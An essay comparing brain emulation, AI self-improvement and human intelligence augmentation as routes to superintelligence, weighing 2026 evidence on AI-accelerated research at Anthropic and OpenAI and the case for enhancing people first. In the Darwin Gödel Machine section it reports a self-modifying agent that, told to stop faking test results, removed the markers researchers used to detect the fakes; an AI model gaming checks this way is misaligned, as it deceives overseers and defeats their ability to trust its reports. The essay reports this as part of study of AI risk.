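The worm shows that a wiring map explains little by itself. Researchers published its first map in 1986, after 15 years' work, and volunteers have been building a simulated worm called OpenWorm since 2011. It can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way by smell. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, because chemicals also carry messages outside the mapped connections. Another team trained artificial neural networks on the first half of worm recordings and tested them on the second half, where their predictions were good for about 20 seconds.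 By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, such a network is a simulation, since it doesn't reproduce the causes of the activity.

Fruit flies have attracted the most attention in 2026. In September, scientists published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*), and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. Programmers soon posted videos in which fly brains seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several of them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one demonstration admitted that it worked on only one song and made little use of what the fly saw.

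The start-up Eon Systems made a more serious attempt in March, when it connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust collects on them, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) discloses several shortcuts. The brain model sends only a few signals to the body, although more than a thousand neurons carry commands out of a real fly's brain. Separate software handles the details of walking, the team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects movement, and vision has almost no influence on what the fly does. The demonstration shows that wiring can explain some simple reactions, but much of the lifelike movement comes from the body software.

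The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, within two years. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that photographing a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the resulting map by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better AI has since made corrections much cheaper, so fast AIs could do this work, but the photography would still take time. A human brain has 2,000 to 3,600 times the volume of a mouse's, so photographing one in five years by the same method would take at least 40,000 microscopes.

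### What the maps leave out

Even a perfect wiring map lacks most of the numbers needed to model a brain. Mineault notes that the map shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them or how readily each neuron fires. The best-known model of the fly's brain gives every neuron the same properties and scales all the connections by a single number. That was enough to link the taste of sugar with feeding, but a useful copy of a scientist would have to do more.

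Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in worms, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain extremely difficult. They recommend first finding rules in small animals for working out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to larger brains.

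Benson-Tilsen stresses the omission of slow processes inside neurons, those that take more than five seconds. Eon's emulated fly lacks learning, hormones and hunger, all of which depend on slower changes. Tests of reflexes, or of the next 20 seconds of activity, would reveal little about these changes. A human emulation with the same gap might follow a sentence but forget the beginning of a proof. Benson-Tilsen says emulation researchers mostly leave this problem alone because they have enough others.

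More thinking would probably help here. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI researchers would greatly enlarge the field. Experiments on the slow processes also take only minutes to days. But checking the complete emulation would be extremely expensive, and Benson-Tilsen notes that a single part is hard to test when nobody knows exactly how it should behave. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

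### When part of a brain is enough

An emulation has to get nearly everything right, whereas an AI developer can benefit from a single good idea. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore warned that work towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. A team that copied the way the cortex learns but got emotions and personal memories badly wrong would not have emulated anyone, but it might have built a very capable AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks that such a partial success could be a major and extremely dangerous advance in AI, partly because the AI would have no skull to limit its size. Its values might also not be quite human, since the parts of the brain most involved in values are less uniform and harder to model.

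Developers have since built powerful AI without emulating a brain, so brain research would now mainly help improve existing AI, though there may be plenty left to borrow. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI designs as fundamentally different from brains, and suggests that emulations could help researchers reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computing problems. Live Science quotes the neuroscientist Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly map, as saying that the fly does sophisticated computing with few neurons and little energy, and that its design could suggest more efficient artificial systems. An AI company could use such a discovery as soon as it had tested the idea in software, while anyone hoping to emulate a person would still have to reproduce the rest of the brain.

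## AI systems designing their successors

An AI company can test a promising idea, from brain research or elsewhere, by training a small model with it, and can often find out within days whether it works. Testing a genetic enhancement in humans takes far longer because a child has to grow up first. But every AI test uses computing power, and results from a small model don't always hold for a large one.

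### How developers make a new model

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns to favour whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

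Researchers can try to improve the training method, the data, the architecture (how the network's parts fit together) or the code that runs everything on the chips. Suppose someone suspects that a model would learn faster from textbooks rewritten as questions and answers. Testing the idea takes roughly these steps:

1. Write the code and prepare a sample of the new data.
2. Train two small models with the same computing power, one on the new data and one on the old.
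3. Compare how well they predict text that neither has seen, or how many test problems they solve.
4. If the new data helped, repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether the gain survives.
5. Combine the change with others that passed, and use them all in the next large training run.

The training run that produces a finished model is only the last step in a long search. Denain and Wu, who studied AI companies' spending for the research group Epoch AI, point out that companies also use computing power to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release.

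AI systems can help develop their successors by suggesting changes, writing the code, monitoring training runs and analysing the results. A company can then use the finished model to help develop the next one.

### Rewriting a program and training a successor

A system can design a better AI by rewriting itself, as Eurisko did, or by helping to train a separate model that replaces it. Modern language models aren't well suited to rewriting themselves, because they consist mostly of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to make a model generally more intelligent by editing those numbers one at a time. Systems that rewrite themselves therefore usually change the software around the model, such as its tools and its procedure for checking answers.

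The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a well-documented example. It began as a simple programming agent. In each round, the agent read its own code and a record of its failures, chose something to improve and wrote the change. The new version then attempted a set of test problems. Working versions went into an archive, and the system could build on any of them, including lower-scoring ones.

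After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original. On a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and had begun making several attempts and choosing among them.

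Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent proposed all the changes, so improvements could not help produce further improvements. This version reached 39%. By this comparison, 19 of the 30 points came from ordinary trial and selection, and the feedback loop added the other 11. The loop can also go wrong. When the researchers asked the system to stop making up results for tests it had never run, one version removed the markers they used to detect made-up results.

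AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is an example of AI helping to train a successor. Google's Gemini models suggested changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions became the starting point for more suggestions. One task was to find a better way to divide up large calculations used in training Gemini itself. The new method made that part of the code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The overall saving was small because that code accounted for only a small part of the total work.

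### From more code to faster progress

AI systems do much more of this work in 2026, but it's hard to tell how much this has sped up progress. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This figure measures a share of the work, not of the progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the company would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because people also use Claude for the work they lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly led less important work.

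Counting code can exaggerate the effect much more. In a July note, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered a researcher who produces eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher gets through only about 1.8 times as much work, because the other tasks take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. METR suggests that researchers might write some of it because programming with AI is fun.

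Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a stricter measure, which it calls serial labour acceleration. A company scores four if its AI tools are as valuable to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic had mentioned a fourfold gain in connection with its model Claude Mythos, but according to the essay, the company had very probably not reached four by this measure.

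Employees' estimates are higher still. In October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick, informal polls. It also noted that faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

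### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined unreleased models, computing budgets and records of AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

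This estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that it may therefore overstate how much the models improved at other work. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

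The estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Including unreleased models raised it. Anthropic's previous estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7.

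METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress was twice as fast as before, and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Most of this help came from models assisting people. METR was told that fully autonomous work contributed less, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more.

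Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement for the most important parts of the argument. METR said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

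The finding is more credible because it went against expectations and because Anthropic came to a similar view. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the progress it expected from future models.

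### What OpenAI's pretraining record shows

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well the company's models predicted unseen text after pretraining. The text was computer code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is:

log-perplexity = − average of ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a 37% probability. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, a probability of 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, a probability of 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

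These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. OpenAI explains that new abilities appear as prediction improves, though nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some next tokens are impossible to predict. As models approach that limit, a smaller fall in log-perplexity may represent a larger gain in intelligence.

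In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The record does not show that OpenAI's research as a whole became seven times faster, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and the models' ability to reason at length. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. Most of the company's progress in those years came from the stages of training after pretraining, so the earlier rate looks very slow and the recent change looks larger.

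The bend in the graph also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. One of its leaders then described the model behind the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company stores up improvements for two years and then releases them within months, its graph will bend sharply even if its researchers work at the same speed throughout. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, which is much closer to the old rate than to the new one.

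OpenAI credits the acceleration in pretraining mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part of it to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how much of that improvement came from AI.

### How much each improvement returns

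A company whose AIs double its rate of progress could still face steadily harder problems. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought tried to estimate whether better AI software would produce enough additional research to overcome them. They used a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. Software has doubled in quality when it needs half as much computing power to do the same work.

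In the growth equation used earlier, *r* is λ divided by β. When AIs do all the research on a fixed number of computers, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Davidson and colleagues began with computer vision, which had good records of the number of researchers and the computing power needed to recognise images. Epoch AI had used those records to estimate an *r* of about 1.4. Davidson and colleagues raised this figure because research can make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it because past researchers also had a growing supply of computers for their experiments. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

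The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283 days | About 3,200 years |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 35 days |
| 3.6 | 61 days | About 1 day |

At a value of 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times better in 630 days, compared with 1,000 days without any acceleration, so the change is not sudden. At 3.6, most of the gain arrives within the first nine months, and at 0.4, the explosion ends almost as soon as it begins. Forethought's range includes all of these outcomes.

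Davidson and colleagues estimated a roughly 60% chance that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. They assumed that AIs could already do all the research, which Anthropic's AIs cannot yet do.

The data behind *r* are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress rest on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change the results by nearly a factor of ten. Much of what looks like better algorithms may be better data. If so, the history of researchers inventing algorithms is weak evidence of what a large number of AI programmers would achieve, unless they can improve the data too. *r* may also fall as the easier improvements run out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

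### When there aren't enough computers

Most AI research consists of experiments, and AI systems doing this research need computers both to think and to run the experiments. The most important uncertainty in the case for rapid self-design is probably whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025. They collected data on spending, staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. The amount of computing power bought per researcher should therefore have risen sharply if companies can easily replace researchers with computers, and changed little if they need both in fixed proportions.

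The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and computers can replace each other. At zero, they are like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of computers would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

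Whitfill and Wu's second estimate gave the opposite result. It counted the near-full-size experiments that each company had enough computing power to run. If a company's computing power grows a hundredfold, but its largest model also takes a hundred times as much computing power to train, the company can run a hundred times as many small experiments but no more at full size. By this measure the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero, which implies that progress would soon stall without more computers.

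The difference between these results is enormous. Suppose research labour increases a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, and that labour starts out slightly more important than computing power. With an elasticity of 2.58, research would go about 380 times as fast. With an elasticity of zero, it would go no faster at all. A middle case with an elasticity of 1, which Greenblatt has used, is:

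rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here, multiplying labour by a thousand makes progress about 45 times as fast. To double the rate of progress without more computers, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. METR reached the same figure in its July note. Even if the twelvefold productivity gain in the staff poll were real, it would make progress only about four times as fast.

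Which estimate is more accurate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Such experiments can miss the value of an idea, as happened with multi-query attention, a change to language models that saves memory. Epoch AI explains that researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, and saw little benefit. It later became important in large models. An AI that had run a million small experiments might well have rejected the idea.

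Experiments published later in 2025 suggest that this case was not unusual. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They explained much of the rest by testing models of different sizes. Most of the total gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows as models get larger.

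This is evidence for the more pessimistic view, because some of the most valuable discoveries might be hard to recognise without large experiments. But to discover that transformers were better, researchers only needed to train models in a range of sizes large enough to see the trend, not the largest model possible. Better researchers might learn to predict the trend from fewer runs, in the same way that well-chosen experiments shortened the wait in the brain study.

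METR's findings come closest to a direct test, and they can be read two ways. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no clear sign that a lack of computers for experiments would stop further progress in the following 12 months. But METR had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and was not confident in this conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. Research compute, the computing power a company uses for all its research, is different from the computing power used for training, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong reason to buy more research compute. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it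 by about 46%. Allowing for a matching increase in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Whether this weakens the loop depends on why the company bought the computers. If it bought them because AI had made them more useful, AI still caused the purchase and could cause another. But the next round would then depend on how quickly manufacturers can make chips and builders can put up data centres, which would bring back some of the delays that software was supposed to avoid.

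### Work that is easy to check

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both relied on tests that scored every attempt automatically. Many important research decisions have no such test, such as whether a question is worth a year's work, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this leads to superintelligence, and they think AI's effects will lag behind its abilities because people and organisations will change slowly.

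There is good evidence of such a gap within AI research. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and excessive flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. TASTE, published by Baig, Joren and Benton the same month, tests whether a model can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored close to 50% and another scored below it.

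The rise in Claude's agreement with Anthropic's researchers at difficult points in their work is more encouraging. However, choosing the next step in a project someone has already designed is easier than judging which project to begin. Models could get much better at choosing next steps without getting better at judging which projects to begin.

Companies' records of ordinary work also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete reliably. The tasks AI completed reliably were much shorter than benchmark trends implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than some influential forecasts had predicted.

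The gap may matter less in AI research than in most other fields, because AI research has unusually good tests. Log-perplexity is a single number that a computer can calculate without human judgment, and OpenAI's record suggests that lowering it brings broad new abilities. An AI with poor taste in research questions could still try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that lower the number. AlphaEvolve worked in much the same way.

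This method works best when tests take little time and computing power. If a company can run only three large training experiments this month, somebody has to choose them, and a bad choice wastes both. Poor judgement and a shortage of computing power therefore make each other worse. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. An AI that is excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing them would speed up research considerably, but the research would still depend on people.

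The gap could also close, because companies can train models on researchers' past decisions and how their projects turned out. This gives the models some of the feedback that people get during a career. But there are far fewer completed research projects to learn from than programs or mathematics problems, and an ambitious project's outcome may not be clear for years.

### A faster rate, with perhaps a small jump

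Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method. Making two years of progress in one year puts the company one year ahead of its earlier trend, and even a moderate discontinuity requires being ten years ahead. METR's data fit a lasting increase in the rate of progress much better than a one-time jump.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a small, sudden improvement with Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's previous ones, so part of the apparent acceleration might come from a single increase in size, though growth would still be faster afterwards. The graph contains too few models to tell whether there was a jump.

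OpenAI's record shows a larger change. Nine months at the new rate would lower log-perplexity by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. The company would then be about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, less than half the lead AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The gain was also spread across several models. Since the earlier trend was nearly flat, measuring the change in years exaggerates it, as it did for the Eiffel Tower.

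The picture is less clear across many developers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability. The acceleration came at about the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, an approach that human researchers developed. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to reveal a real change.

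Several companies' combined growth rate can rise even if no single company is growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. A similar shift towards a fast-improving company could make the whole field's abilities appear to accelerate.

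In a feedback loop, the rate of progress should keep rising as better models speed up work on their successors. There are hints of this at Anthropic, where the estimated speedup was at least 1.5 when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then 1.7 with its next model, Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 once METR included newer unreleased models. These estimates come from overlapping data and are too uncertain to establish a trend. The record so far would look much the same if the company had doubled its speed once and then stayed at the new rate.

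## Which route comes first, and the case for choosing the slower one

As of late 2026, AI self-design is clearly ahead. AI systems are speeding up work on their successors, while nobody has yet made a healthy adult much more intelligent. Several writers predicted which route would lead, and some of their reasons have held up better than others.

### What earlier writers expected

Vinge backed intelligence amplification in 1993 because he thought engineers would have to work out what people really are before they could build a machine that matched them. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Of the amplification projects he listed, he thought the internet was progressing fastest and might reach that level first.

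Vinge's dates could still prove right, but his main reason has not held up, because developers did not need to work out what people are. They trained networks to predict text that people had written, and so captured many results of human thought without understanding how brains produce it. Much of that text came from the internet, which Vinge had considered the most promising project for amplifying people. He had expected such exchanges, writing that work on AI would often have applications in amplification, and vice versa.

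Chalmers expected enhancement with a biological core to be at best a first stage, after which people would either discard the core or design wholly new systems. AI has since advanced without that first stage. He was right to expect more from machine learning than from programming an intelligence directly. His dates now look too cautious, because he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Some earlier forecasts were too early. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity, or runaway growth in intelligence, by 2021.

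Bostrom thought that machines would eventually overtake people, however much people improved themselves. He wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that machines could ultimately process far more information than any enhanced cortex. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from his book, adds that minor differences in brain size and wiring explain the gap between our achievements and those of other apes, and that far greater changes are possible in machines. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science, which would bring forward the day when machines overtake us. *SRG 4*, a guide to the book, summarises his view that genetic technologies might make the average person more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but that most routes probably still end in machine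 superintelligence.

Bostrom's order looks right so far. His claim about enhanced people remains untested because no such people exist. He also hoped that the developers of powerful AI would understand it deeply, and warned that methods relying on sheer computing power could succeed without that understanding. The way large models are trained fits that warning well.

### The dates that forecasters give now

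Forecasts have changed a lot even within 2026. In early 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario in which AI could plausibly overtake people at many kinds of thinking by 2027. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged in February that progress had run at about two-thirds of the expected pace, and moved its forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. It then began moving its dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

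The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The term here means an AI so capable that a company would dismiss its human researchers rather than give up the AI, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

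They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group also used its larger model of AI progress, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings at Anthropic, which gave a middle estimate of February 2027.

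The rough agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given under a 4% chance to the acceleration that the report implies. Lifland and colleagues offered some explanations for this failure but could not settle on one. Until they do, there is little reason to trust the corrected model's forecasts to within a year.

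In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also noted that small changes in how fast progress accelerates make a large difference to the date.

More cautiously, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect slow human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. This gives augmentation no advantage, because genetic enhancement needs regulators, clinics and families, which also change slowly.

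Augmentation would come first only if most AI forecasts were wrong by decades. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, Benson-Tilsen guessed that a project with $200 million to $1 billion could develop a strong genetic method in 5 to 10 years. If the first children born using it began research at 20 to 25, they would start between 2051 and 2061.

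One reader raised this delay as an objection to Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026). Benson-Tilsen had argued that the work was worthwhile despite the delay, because having enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would still meaningfully reduce the risk. The table shows how this reduction depends on the pace of AI. For simplicity, it assumes that the chance of superintelligent AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is the same every year.

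| Yearly chance of superintelligent AI | Chance it has not arrived after 25 years | After 40 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

At 5% a year, gaining a decade raises the chance that the enhanced researchers arrive in time from 8% to 13%, which is a large gain if humanity's survival depends on it. At 10%, gaining a decade adds only one percentage point, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about the next two years, it adds almost nothing. The argument is most persuasive to people who think current AI methods may stall or governments may stop their development.

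### How each route could help the other

If enhanced people were free to choose their work, some would surely work on AI, which offers money, status and hard technical puzzles. Their work could shorten augmentation's lead over AI, or let AI reach superintelligence first, as Bostrom expected.

AI could also speed up augmentation. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using AI more capable than GPT-4 but below human level to speed up biological research, so that enhanced or emulated brains arrive before human-level AI. One reader replied that emulation, good implants and changes to embryos would all probably come too late.

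The plan needs a long period in which AI can transform biology but not AI research. That seems unlikely, because AI research gets results much sooner than biology does. The essay also counts rough, brain-inspired programs as biological superintelligence. Such programs might not share human motives, so building them first would not necessarily be safer.

Superintelligent AI might make augmentation much easier, perhaps by finding ways to change adults instead of waiting for children to grow up. If people used its methods to become superintelligent, augmentation would be their route to superintelligence, but AI would have reached it first. The conclusion that augmentation leads to superintelligence could then be true of individuals without helping us predict which kind of superintelligence comes first.

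The people who took this late route might also change beyond recognition. Vinge's greatest hope was that humans would become their own successors, but he wondered what kinship a vastly enlarged mind could feel with the person it had once been. If Chalmers was right about the limits of living tissue, these people would eventually have to give up their biological brains too.

### The case for enhancing people first

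Some people, including Bostrom, have wanted more capable people in charge before anyone builds a superintelligence. Augmentation that came later would not serve that aim. Bostrom expected enhanced people to hasten AI, but he thought it would be better on balance if they oversaw its arrival.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people, has a solution, but that today's researchers are not capable enough to know reliably when they have found it. Alchemists were similarly wrong to be confident that they could turn lead into gold. Most sciences recover from such mistakes because researchers can try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

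Yudkowsky and Soares also reject leaving the problem to AI. They argue that an AI capable of solving it would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. They describe enhanced humans as "pre-aligned" because they would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. If these people were somewhat more able than Einstein, they might notice their own wishful thinking and stop believing in ideas that were going to fail.

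These researchers would only need to be capable enough to design a safe superintelligent AI, not superintelligent themselves. Augmentation would then be the first stage of a route that ends in a superintelligent machine, as Chalmers expected, although people would choose to delay the later stages.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) argues more generally that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger from AI. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. Benson-Tilsen also argues that good results usually take more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Extra thinking should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than it helps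 people who only want to make it powerful.

The argument from coincidence, which Benson-Tilsen admits is not a proof, is weaker than it sounds. Even if the present level of human intelligence is far from ideal, a moderate increase could make matters worse if people became able to build dangerous AI sooner without becoming able to control it. Today's laws and customs also developed among people with today's abilities, and might work less well for people with different ones.

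The surgical comparison is more convincing, but it supports the plan only if there is time to acquire the knowledge. Someone who can already build a dangerous AI may not wait for others to learn to build a safe one.

### The halt it would need

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that their plan cannot work alongside continued AI development. They want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem. If Benson-Tilsen's dates are right and the research takes ten years, a halt that began now would have to last until sometime between 2061 and 2071.

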